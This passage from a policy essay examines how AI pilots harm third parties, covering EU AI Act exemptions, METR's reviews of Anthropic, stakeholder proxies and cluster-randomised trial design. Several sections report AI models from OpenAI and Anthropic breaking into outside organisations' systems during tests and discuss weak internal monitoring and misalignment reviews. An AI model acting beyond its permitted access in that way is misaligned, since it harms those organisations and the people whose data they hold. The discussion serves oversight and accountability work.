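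The timing of assessments is another weakness. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be much more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it may not have to reassess the model until the next scheduled report. The EU's code ties reassessment to changes in what a model can do, which is better in principle, but the developer still decides which changes are material.

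Regulators also have trouble finding out which systems to ask about. A product on the market attracts complaints, reviews and journalists, whereas an internal system may leave no trace outside the company. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circularity, in which an official may need information to establish that a system falls under the law but can demand that information only once they know it does. New York's register helps officials find the companies but not the systems those companies run internally.

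Even if companies complied fully with the state laws, their assessments would leave out most of the harms that pilots cause. The internal-use assessments concern catastrophic risks, which California defines as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that cost two million people £40 each would fall far below the damage threshold.

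The deadlines for reporting incidents also start only when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic's models had entered outside systems up to three months before the company looked, so a 15-day limit would not have helped during that time. A duty to search test records regularly would have helped the affected organisations more.

Kwon and Casper recognise that stricter rules could burden legitimate research. A company may use the same model for work and for experiments on the same day, and no simple legal definition separates the two. Rules based on what a model can access could avoid some of this difficulty, because a model that can reach the internet or customers' data can harm outsiders whether its developer calls the activity research or deployment.

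### The dispute over the July 2026 tests

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during tests, so European officials now have to decide how far the AI Act applies to a developer's internal activities. The relevant rules are those for general-purpose models, not Article 27, and they require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

The companies' best argument is probably Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts questioned in October whether the Act applied, because both sets of incidents happened during tests. A second exemption, Article 2(6), is less useful to them. It covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research,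 and Kwon and Casper argue that work on commercial models should not qualify.

The Commission could answer that the duty to assess risk begins before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including its development. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the code applies only to models that already fall under the Act. On that reading, the rules could cover a model's earlier tests if it was later released but might not if it never left the company, even though the harm to Hugging Face would be the same.

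The Commission could also argue that the tests took place in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) of the Act does not exempt. The developers intended their models to attack made-up targets, so they can say that these were laboratory tests that went wrong. The Commission would have to persuade a court that a test counts as real-world once the model reaches real systems, whatever its designers intended.

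One of the Act's recitals comes close to making harm to third parties the test for whether the rules for general-purpose models apply. Under the recital, the rules should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of natural persons. A trial that exposes people's personal data would fail the last condition, but the developer may not know this until somebody looks for the harm.

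The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Its AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 December, Stanciuc wrote that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

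### What developers and outside evaluators measure

Developers publish much less about the social effects of their models than outside evaluators do. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outside evaluators. They scored each report on seven topics:

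- bias
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A score of 0 meant the report had nothing on a topic, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant concrete results with little explanation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluators' reports.

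The gap between outside studies and developers' release reports is probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias was included because it reported on bias. But they scored developers' release reports on every topic, including those the reports never mentioned. The scores also measure the amount of detail, not the quality of the evaluation.

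Developers differ a great deal. These are some of the average scores for their release reports:

| Developer | Bias | Environment | Privacy | Data and moderation work | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

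Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) included anything about data and moderation work. The people who do this work may spend their days reading violent or abusive material so that a model's users don't see it. Outside evaluators also published almost nothing on the subject. They can measure a model's bias by querying it, but they can't find out how a contractor treats its staff unless somebody tells them.

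Reporting on bias and environmental impact became less detailed over time. The average score across all seven topics was 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025, though it rose to 0.66 in the third, the last quarter in the data. In interviews, developers gave commercial and political reasons for leaving information out. One said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

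Reuel and colleagues looked only at properties of the models and deliberately left out effects on people and society after deployment, which depend on how an organisation uses a model. A developer with a perfect score could still know nothing about what happened to a hospital's patients or a department's claimants, so the organisation that runs the pilot has to find out.

### When "impacts" drift away from harms

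*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that an organisation can comply with an assessment procedure and still measure the wrong thing. It describes an "impact" as something that developers, experts and regulators construct so that an institution can evaluate a harm and act on it. If the people who suffer the harm have no part in defining the impact, the impact may not reflect the harm, and an organisation may improve its measured impacts without making anyone safer.

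For example, a hospital might define the impact of an AI scribe as the number of errors per 100 notes. Suppose an update cuts trivial errors from 30 to 15 but raises missing allergies from one to three. Total errors fall from 31 to 18, so the assessment shows an improvement, although the errors that could lead to a dangerous prescription have tripled. A patient with an allergy would have told the hospital to count those errors separately.

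The organisation being assessed also has some influence over the definitions. It holds the data, employs the people who understand the system, and benefits from a measure it can meet. The Canadian scoring system is open to this criticism because it awards points for a precaution whether or not the precaution protects anybody.

Defenders of impact assessments can reply that every evaluation uses stand-ins for harm, including crash tests and court awards of damages. If impacts were left undefined, managers would have only the time savings to consider. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, made a more practical case in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argued that assessments are meant to make companies consider social effects early, while a design is still easy to change, and to create records policymakers can learn from. An imperfect assessment can do both, though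 Selbst also warned that companies may turn the process into a compliance exercise.

This reply is a convincing defence of having assessments but a much less convincing defence of any particular measure. Metcalf and colleagues wanted affected people to help decide what counts as an impact, not to abolish assessments.

An organisation can also check its measures against harms that have already happened. The hospital could take 50 past cases in which a faulty note led to a patient's injury and see whether its error count would have flagged them. If the count would have missed most of them, the hospital should change it before the pilot starts.

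## Who can speak for people absent from a pilot

Metcalf and colleagues wanted affected people to help define what an assessment measures, but those people are seldom present when an organisation plans a pilot. Some do not know that the pilot exists, and others, such as infants or patients with advanced dementia, are unable to take part. An organisation that wants them represented needs a proxy, meaning a person, body, test device or simulation that stands in for them.

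A proxy might supply information about harm, authority to accept or refuse it, or both. For example, a patient can inform a hospital that a missing allergy matters more than a spelling mistake. The patient also has the authority to tell the doctor to switch off the AI scribe, even without knowing its error rate. A pharmacist may know far more than the patient about what a missing allergy can do, but cannot agree to that risk for the patient. An organisation that overlooks this difference may treat a good list of risks as consent to them.

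### Four routes to representation

Whittington and MacRae named four ways to give people standing, and each combines the two differently. Suppose a benefits agency plans to pilot an AI system that recommends decisions on housing claims.

Claimants could take part in the decision, for example by sitting on the board that approves the pilot. They would bring information, and they would also have authority if the board needed their votes. Alternatively, the agency could survey claimants' preferences, for example by asking how much longer they would wait for a decision if that made a wrongful refusal less likely. The survey would provide information but give claimants no authority, because the agency could go ahead with the pilot whatever the results.

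When people have no meaningful preferences about the pilot, an analyst can measure their welfare instead. A two-year-old has no opinion on automated claims but is worse off if the family loses its home, and the agency can check how many families lost their homes. The fourth route is representation by someone the affected people did not choose, such as an advocate the agency appoints. Any authority the advocate has comes from the law or the agency, not from the claimants.

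Whittington and MacRae suggested handling disputes about standing either by changing which experts do the analysis or by having the experts deal directly with politicians. The second option matters here because only somebody with a right to decide can give consent, however good the analysis is.

### How the proxies compare

| Proxy | Knowledge of the harm | Independence | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
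| Affected people | First-hand, but limited to what they notice | High, unless they depend on the organisation | Their own, if the organisation respects it | High when they are hard to find |
| Elected or membership body | Good on problems that members share | High if members choose and fund it | Sometimes legal, but only for its members | Low once the body exists |
| Appointed advocate | Depends on contact with the person | Depends on who appoints and pays | Whatever the law or organisation grants | Moderate |
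| Domain expert | Good on causes, weaker on daily life | Low for the organisation's own staff | None | Moderate |
| Outside evaluator | Good with access to internal records | Mixed | None without a law or contract | High |
| AI-simulated stakeholder | A guess based on a model's training | Depends on whoever designs it | None | Very low |

Affected people know things that nobody else would think to measure. In Friedman and colleagues' study of the office window, people in the plaza objected to the camera more than the office workers' answers would have suggested. Affected people can also act on their own authority, as cURL's volunteers did when they stopped paying for bug reports. But the volunteers' authority covered only their own project, so they had no say over the tools that produced the reports.

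A works council, which employees elect, has considerable power over a pilot. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology able to monitor staff, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. If an AI assistant's logs show how fast people work, a code reviewer whose colleagues are trying it out could therefore have a representative with a say over the pilot. The council represents employees, though, so a volunteer who receives the same company's code has no vote. Groups that represent some affected people can also support policies that harm others. An association of open-source maintainers, for example, might support closing suspicious submissions unread, which would harm newcomers who had written their changes by hand.

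Except in emergencies, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the NHS in England and Wales to bring in an independent advocate before giving serious medical treatment to someone who lacks the capacity to decide and has no suitable friend or relative to consult. The advocate can meet the patient in private and examine relevant records. Staff must take the advocate's findings into account but can still decide differently. A hospital could appoint someone with similar access for patients who can't speak for themselves in an AI pilot, although the Act does not require this.

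Domain experts can find harm that victims cannot see. The specialists in Palm and colleagues' study compared AI-written notes with doctors' notes and found invented content that most patients could not have recognised. But *ECHO*, by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, cites research suggesting that experts' biases can narrow the harms they consider, whereas laypeople may notice effects on everyday life that experts miss.

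The devices in car crash tests are also proxies, but they provide only measurements, and a good head-injury score does not show that pedestrians have agreed to the risk.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's records

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, has had much better access to a developer's internal evidence than the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

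Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, and those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring also matters to outside organisations like those that Anthropic's models entered during tests, because it can determine whether an intrusion lasts hours or months. A representative of those organisations who could read only the public report would have been too reassured.

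An evaluator's request for records can also lead a company to discover harm before the evaluator has analysed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth intrusion while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic might eventually have found the evidence anyway, but the request prompted it to look again.

METR's independence depends partly on the terms of its access. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither. The reviewers changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can make reviewers cautious, though. The review was also fairly lightweight, because the reviewers relied entirely on the internal report and could not check it against the company's other records.

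METR's access then improved. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessors and could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential information. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning.

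SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

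The criticism that embedded evaluators lack authority is hard to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have a government's legal powers behind them. METR can publish an objection and hope that Anthropic responds. Objections can have some effect. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

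METR's ties to the company are a good reason for caution, but they have not stopped it from disagreeing in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement does not prove that METR is independent, because outsiders cannot tell what a reviewer with weaker ties to the company would have concluded from the same evidence.

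This kind of work takes a lot of staff time. The study of research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work on a single question. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. A hospital with a three-month pilot would be unlikely to get similar help for free.

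METR was also looking for catastrophes, so its reviews contain little about ordinary harm. An outside evaluator can answer a question very well and still represent affected people badly if those people would have asked a different question.

### ECHO and the students who imagined being patients

ECHO is a method for asking people what could go wrong with an AI system before it exists, when there are no harms or records to examine. Tantalaki and colleagues start from biases that can enter a system as people design, test and use it, such as training data that underrepresents part of the population, and ask what harms each bias could cause and to whom.

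The researchers tried it on disease diagnosis and hiring. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, proposed the people and organisations involved, and the researchers narrowed the list to four for each field. For diagnosis, these were a patient, marginalised groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution. For hiring, they were an applicant, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. GPT-4 then helped write a short scenario for each combination of field, role and one of five types of bias, 40 in all. Each scenario was written in the second person and included a question about what harm the system might do.

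The respondents were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and aged 18 to 25. After an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm, each of them read two scenarios and picked up to two harms from a list, such as losing an opportunity or losing privacy. GPT-4 answered the questions for all 40 scenarios as an additional respondent. For each scenario, the researchers kept harm h if

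number who chose h ÷ number who answered ≥ 0.5

If no harm reached half, they kept the most popular one and any others within five percentage points of it. They put the results in a grid with a row for each role and a column for each bias, then used statistical tests to find which links between biases and harms stood out.

Tantalaki and colleagues found that these links varied with context, so a single checklist for every AI system would miss some of them. The tests supported some specific links, which the researchers also found plausible in theory. Those links could help a hospital decide which harms to look for before it has its own data.

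The answers are still opinions about imaginary events. Each of the 251 students read two scenarios, so an average of 12 or 13 people judged each one. If half of them chose a harm, the share among all similar students could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%. The lecture may also have suggested answers to the students, although it was meant to ensure that everyone understood the terms.

Two of the four roles in each field were for people affected by the AI, a better balance than in most pilots. But the researchers recruited students, not patients or members of marginalised groups. Some students no doubt belonged to such groups, and many had probably applied for jobs, so their answers about hiring may be better informed than their answers about illness. An older patient with several chronic conditions might worry about something not on the list.

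The list also left out harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage or the reinforcement of institutional inequities, because the researchers thought these were too diffuse to trace to one design decision. Leaving them out made the questions easier to answer, but many of the people harmed in these ways are third parties.

ECHO describes itself as participatory, and its respondents did help identify harms, but they had no power to accept or reject a system. An organisation that used the method would have a better list of questions for patients but would still need to ask them.

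### Simulated stakeholders

A cheaper approach is to have a language model play the affected people. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tested this on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Their method has three stages:

1. The researchers start with a few obvious roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A language model playing each role names others who are affected or have influence. The software merges near-duplicates and repeats the process until no new roles appear or it reaches a set limit.
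2. Each role becomes an AI agent, and the software connects the agents in a network. An agent reads the risks that its neighbours have listed and adds its own. The best version was a "small-world" network, with tight clusters of related roles and a few links between clusters.
3. The software ranks the risks by who raised them.

In the version that found the most original risks, the ranking was

score of a risk = Σ betweenness of each agent who raised it

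An agent's betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. A parent, for example, may connect a cluster of family roles with a cluster of schools. The agent playing a parent warned that a user might come to rely on the chatbot and neglect real relationships, and expert raters gave this risk the highest mark for novelty. They gave the lowest mark to the product manager agent's suggestion that the chatbot might not work with existing infrastructure. A parent is often an affected third party, so this ranking could draw attention to people whom a survey of users would leave out.

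On a five-point scale for novelty, the method scored about 1.1 points higher than a single language model asked for a list, and about 0.5 points higher than a group of agents without a network. But the researchers matched the simulated risks to 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had suggested in workshops, and used only the matches in this comparison. Harms that no practitioner had thought of apparently didn't count towards the scores, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the simulation finds entirely new ones.

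The matching also gives some idea of what simulations miss. Of the practitioners' 244 risks, 136 (56%) had no match in the simulations, although a stricter or looser definition of a match would change the figure. The practitioners were themselves chatbot users, so the comparison does not show how many concerns of parents, teachers or pharmacists the agents failed to raise.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the list helped real people. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Six teams began with risks from the simulation and five with the same number of risks from the practitioners. Everyone then worked outwards from immediate consequences to later ones:

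| Average number of risks per team | Started with simulated risks | Started with practitioners' risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second step | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third step | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The extra risks all came from the later steps, which is promising because harm to third parties is often indirect. Teams with the simulated list also found more than twice as many social, economic and environmental risks, though slightly fewer about privacy and security. However, with only 11 teams, one or two talkative groups could account for much of the difference. The researchers counted and sorted the risks but did not have anyone judge whether the additional ones were realistic, and a longer list is useful only if somebody can tell which risks deserve attention.

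### The case against simulated groups

A language model learns about people from text, and some groups appear there mostly through what others have written about them. Zhou and colleagues warn that a simulated member of a marginalised community may be an "algorithmic caricature", because models can absorb bias from historically skewed data. They also think simulations may miss harms rooted in culture, emotion or experience.

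For example, a model playing a housing claimant with limited English would probably generate a complaint about a badly translated letter. The complaint might omit that claimants take such letters to an advice charity, which is closed on the day the agency sends them out. The agency would then have a statement labelled as the claimant's view but missing the most useful part, and a reader could mistake it for the group's own view because it sounds plausible.

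The designers' choices can also give some people's concerns less weight. When Zhou and colleagues arranged the agents in a hierarchy like a company's, the novelty score was 2.95, compared with 3.18 for a small-world network under the same ranking. They suggest that agents playing middle managers may have toned down users' unusual concerns before these reached the top. Ranking by an agent's number of connections favours widely shared concerns, while ranking by betweenness favours concerns from people who link different groups. Whoever picks the ranking therefore partly decides whose problems look important.

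This study provides little direct evidence of misrepresentation. Zhou and colleagues cite other research on stereotypes in language models, but they did not compare their agents with real members of the groups the agents played, and they call for future work to do so. Until someone does, an organisation has little basis for trusting a simulated patient's account of being a patient.

The first stage of the method is easier to defend because it produces names of groups to contact, and an organisation can check a name with a phone call. If a model playing a claimant suggests that advice charities might be affected, stereotyped reasons for the suggestion do not matter much, because the charities can explain what actually happens.

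### Is a poor proxy better than none?

Supporters of cheap proxies can argue that most organisations will not consult affected people anyway, so even a flawed substitute is an improvement. This is true only if the proxy adds useful information and does not displace real consultation that would have been better.

The evidence for the first premise is strongest for METR, whose reviewers saw examples that the public could not. It is weaker for simulations, which made teams' lists longer, though no one checked the lists' quality. It is weaker still for ECHO, whose results have not been compared with harms that later occurred. A proxy can also leave decision-makers worse informed. The leg used in American crash tests can deflect under a tall bumper and make a dangerous truck look safe, and a simulated patient who raises no objections could likewise make a harmful pilot look safe to a hospital's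 managers.

On the second premise, neither ECHO nor the simulation study followed organisations to see whether they consulted fewer people afterwards. Zhou and colleagues want organisers to use their tool to prepare for workshops, and suggest that its results could help justify paying to recruit a neglected group. They also say that nobody should submit its output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real stakeholders. The warning is sensible because a simulation costs little, but it is not evidence that organisations have replaced stakeholder evidence with simulated output.

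Even complete displacement would not always defeat the argument. Let q be the chance that an organisation would have consulted affected people without the proxy, c the share of harms that consultation would find, and a the share that the proxy finds. If the proxy ends all consultation, it still finds more harm on average when

a > q × c

Suppose consultation would find 60% of harms and the proxy finds 20%. The proxy would find more harms on average if the organisation would have consulted people less than a third of the time. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, only about 14% of respondents who expected to affect non-users had involved them. At that rate, consultation would find an average of 8.4% of harms, less than half of what the proxy finds. An organisation that would have consulted people half the time would find 30%, so it should not replace consultation with the proxy.

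The percentages for c and a are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either. The calculation also assumes that using a proxy doesn't make managers more confident. If a tidy report based on simulated patients persuades them to extend a pilot to a million real ones, total harm could rise even though more harms have been identified.

More importantly, the formula measures only information. None of the substitutes, whether a simulation, a panel of students or a crash-test device, adds any authority, so an organisation that uses one instead of consultation loses whatever consent it would have obtained. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for better information when the burden is small and reversible, such as a slightly longer wait. It is much harder to justify when the pilot involves reading people's private messages, because their main complaint may be that nobody asked them.

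### When participation is only a token

Critics of consultation point out that real people can also be included only for show. An organisation may invite a few patients to a meeting after it has signed the contract, thank them for their views, change nothing, and then describe the pilot as participatory. Canada's impact assessment partly allows this, since a department earns points for consulting people whether or not it acts on what they say.

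Token participation can be worse than openly leaving patients out. It takes up patients' time and lets managers answer later complaints by saying that patients were consulted. The patients who attend may also be unrepresentative, because weekday meetings are easier for people who are retired or paid to attend than for carers who work shifts.

Still, consultation that begins as a formality can have consequences that simulating claimants with an AI agent can't. Even a claimant who attends a pointless meeting learns that the pilot exists, and can then tell a journalist, a lawyer or other claimants.

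Whether participation is real or token depends on what the organisation must do when people object. A works council can withhold its agreement, and NHS staff must consider what an advocate reports. A focus group usually can't withhold agreement or require anyone to consider its views. An organisation that does not want to give affected people a veto can still commit in advance to answering their objections publicly and naming who will decide. Its managers would keep their authority, but they could no longer present attendance at a meeting as agreement.

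## Designing a pilot that counts third parties

Consulting people, or using a proxy for them, can give an organisation a list of harms to look for. To find out whether those harms happen, it has to build them into the pilot before anyone starts using the AI system. The design has six steps:

1. List the affected third parties and how harm could reach each of them.
2. Choose a metric for each party, and a source of data that the users do not control.
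3. Randomise in a way that makes spillovers visible.
4. Set harm limits.
5. Keep measuring after the pilot ends.
6. Publish the results for each party separately.

Suppose a benefits agency has 625 offices that each send about 400 decision letters a quarter, or a million a year in total. A caseworker decides each claim and writes a letter with the decision, the amount, the reasons and the appeal deadline. A checker in the same office then reads it. At present, 4% of letters go out with a serious error, such as a wrong amount or deadline. The agency wants to try an AI system that drafts the letters.

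The agency and its numbers are invented, but governments are adopting similar tools. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some American states are introducing chatbots to answer questions about who qualifies for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

### Whom the letters could harm

The agency can start by tracing a letter from the case file to the claimant. A database supplies the facts, the AI system writes a draft, the caseworker edits it, the checker approves it, a contractor prints it, and the claimant may take it to an advice charity. As Neumann and Singh point out, each organisation in such a chain usually sees only its own part, so the agency will have to ask the contractor and the charity what can go wrong at their stage.

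The UK's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests a "pre-mortem", a workshop in which people assume the project has failed and propose reasons why. It mentions participants such as the tool's developers, the project's design team and the end users. Here the end users are caseworkers, who rarely see what happens after a letter arrives. A charity adviser would know much more about that.

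| Affected third party | How harm could reach them | Metric | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | A wrong amount or deadline costs them money or an appeal | Serious errors per 100 letters | A central quality team |
| Claimants with limited English | They may not notice that a fluent letter is wrong | The same, counted separately | The same team, with extra letters from this group |
| Claimants hiding from a violent ex-partner | A letter to the ex-partner reveals where they live | Disclosures per million letters | A search of every letter for details of another household |
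| Advice charities | More people need help with letters | Visits about decision letters | The charities' own counts |
| Landlords | Rent arrives late | Days of delay | Payment records |
| Checkers | AI drafts take longer to check | Minutes per letter and unpaid overtime | Time records |

No such list will be complete. The guidance also describes outcome harvesting, in which evaluators collect evidence of any change during a project and then work backwards to see whether the project contributed to it. The agency could phone a few charities each month and ask what has changed, without mentioning the letters.

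### Metrics and data that users do not control

Appeals would be a dangerous measure of wrong decisions here, though they look convenient and the guidance uses them that way in its example about grant fraud. If an AI-drafted letter gives the wrong deadline or doesn't mention the right to appeal until page three, fewer claimants will appeal, so the pilot will appear to make fewer wrong decisions. The agency should therefore have somebody read the letters.

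The readers should not gain from a favourable result or know which letters the AI system drafted. A central quality team could read the letters if its managers are not responsible for the pilot. Independent reviewers do find problems. According to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the American military, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported in 2023 that an automated claims-processing system had missed relevant information, which led to inaccurate decisions.

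A recent trial in Colorado shows how much the choice of measure can matter. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that drafts follow-up questions for people who claim unemployment benefit and for their former employers. A quality assurance team scored questions from the AI system alone, from staff who used it and from staff who worked unaided. Staff rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the agency's past records. But it did not improve quality or speed compared with the unaided staff in the same trial, though it may have made work more consistent across staff.

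A user survey and a before-and-after comparison would each have given an agency good reason to buy the system. Only the randomised comparison showed that staff did equally well without it. The Colorado trial used old claims, so it put nobody's benefits at risk but could not show what would happen to claimants, which a pilot with live letters can do.

### Randomising whole offices

The simplest trial would give the AI system to randomly chosen caseworkers and compare their letters with their colleagues'. But caseworkers in an office share a checker, so longer AI drafts could leave the checker less time for letters that other caseworkers wrote by hand, and more errors could get through in those letters too. The comparison would not attribute those extra errors to the AI system.

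Cluster randomisation deals with this by allocating whole offices, so that either every caseworker in an office gets the AI system or none does. Vaccine researchers use the same method to test whether vaccination protects people who did not receive it. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes a trial in 20 Senegalese villages, where children in some villages got a flu vaccine and children in the others got a polio vaccine. The researchers monitored everyone in the villages. In the second year, they estimated that the programme had cut cases of one flu strain by 56% among people who had not had the flu vaccine.

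Cluster trials need larger samples. To see how much larger, start by treating every letter as independent. The agency wants to be able to detect a rise in serious errors from 4% to 5%, as in the earlier example of housing claims. It chooses a 5% significance level, which means that if the AI system made no difference, the trial would wrongly report one 5% of the time. It also chooses 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real rise of this size 80% of the time. Each of the two groups in the comparison is an "arm". The number of letters in each arm is

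(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket reflects how much the error rates would vary by chance. The last bracket is the difference the agency wants to detect. Because the formula squares it, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many letters.

Letters from one office are not really independent, because they share a checker, a manager and local habits. The intra-office correlation measures how much more alike two letters from the same office are than two letters from different offices. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if the letters in each office are either all wrong or all right. Suppose past letters show a correlation of 0.005. That looks negligible, but it means that offices' underlying error rates have a standard deviation of about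 1.4 percentage points, so plenty of offices are below 3% or above 5%. The trial must be larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (letters per office − 1) × correlation = 1 + 399 × 0.005 ≈ 3

The agency therefore needs about 20,200 letters in each arm, which at 400 letters per office means 51 offices per arm.

Running the trial for longer would help little. With 800 letters from each office, the agency would still need 43 offices per arm, and if the correlation stayed the same, it would need at least 34 however long the trial lasted. Adding offices helps much more. If the quality team scored only 100 letters from each office, the agency would need 101 offices per arm, but the team would have half as many letters to read.

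Small groups need their own comparison. Suppose a tenth of claimants have limited English, and the error rate in their letters doubles from 4% to 8% while everyone else's stays at 4%. The overall rate rises only to 4.4%, an increase that a trial with 51 offices per arm would usually miss. If the agency looks at this group alone, 17 offices per arm are enough to detect the doubling. The agency should name such groups before the trial, because an evaluator who tries dozens of groups afterwards will probably find a difference in at least one by chance.

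### Giving the system to part of an office

A cluster trial can show that errors rise when a whole office uses the AI system, but not whether the extra errors come from the drafts or from overworked checkers. The agency needs to know which to fix the problem.

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out a method for separating the two in 2008. As *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains, the researchers first randomise what share of each group will get the treatment, and then randomise which people in the group get it. In the benefits agency, some offices would have no AI users, some would give the system to half their caseworkers, and some would give it to everyone. If all caseworkers write the same number of letters, the error rates might look like this:

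| Share of caseworkers with AI | Letters by AI users | Letters by other caseworkers | All letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Half | 4.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| All | 5.0% | | 5.0% |

These results contain several different effects:

- The direct effect compares users with non-users in the same offices. It is 4.8 − 4.4 = 0.4 percentage points.
- The indirect effect, or spillover, compares non-users in the half-and-half offices with caseworkers in offices without AI. It is 4.4 − 4.0 = 0.4 points.
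- The total effect compares users in the half-and-half offices with caseworkers in offices without AI. It is 0.8 points.
- The overall effect compares whole offices. It is 0.6 points when half the caseworkers have the system and 1.0 when all of them do.

A trial within offices would have measured only the direct effect, which is less than half the rise a full rollout would cause. The agency might then spend its money only on improving the drafts, when it also needs more checkers.

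Researchers have used such designs to study social programmes. In the French job-search experiment, Crépon and colleagues randomly set the share of job seekers who got help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% in each local labour market. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that randomised villages to different levels of treatment and then randomised households within them. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) found convincing evidence that a large programme to improve school attendance had spillovers.

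The method needs a lot of data, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of 0.4 points in the error rate, the agency would need about 350 offices without AI and 350 where half the caseworkers use it, which is more offices than it has. That may be one reason Halloran knew of no vaccine trial that had randomised at both stages, 16 years after she and Hudgens published the theory. The agency would do better to use a two-stage design for something the AI system is likely to change a lot, such as the time checkers spend on each letter, and an ordinary cluster trial for errors. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) provides methods for planning the sample.

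Both designs usually assume partial interference, meaning that spillovers stay inside each group. This assumption would fail if all 625 offices sent their appeals to one national team. Faulty letters from the AI offices would then delay appeals for claimants everywhere, so comparing offices would show no difference in waiting times. The agency could randomise whole regions if each had its own appeals team. It could instead track the national team's backlog before and during the pilot, but this is weaker evidence because other things may change in the same months.

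### Setting harm limits

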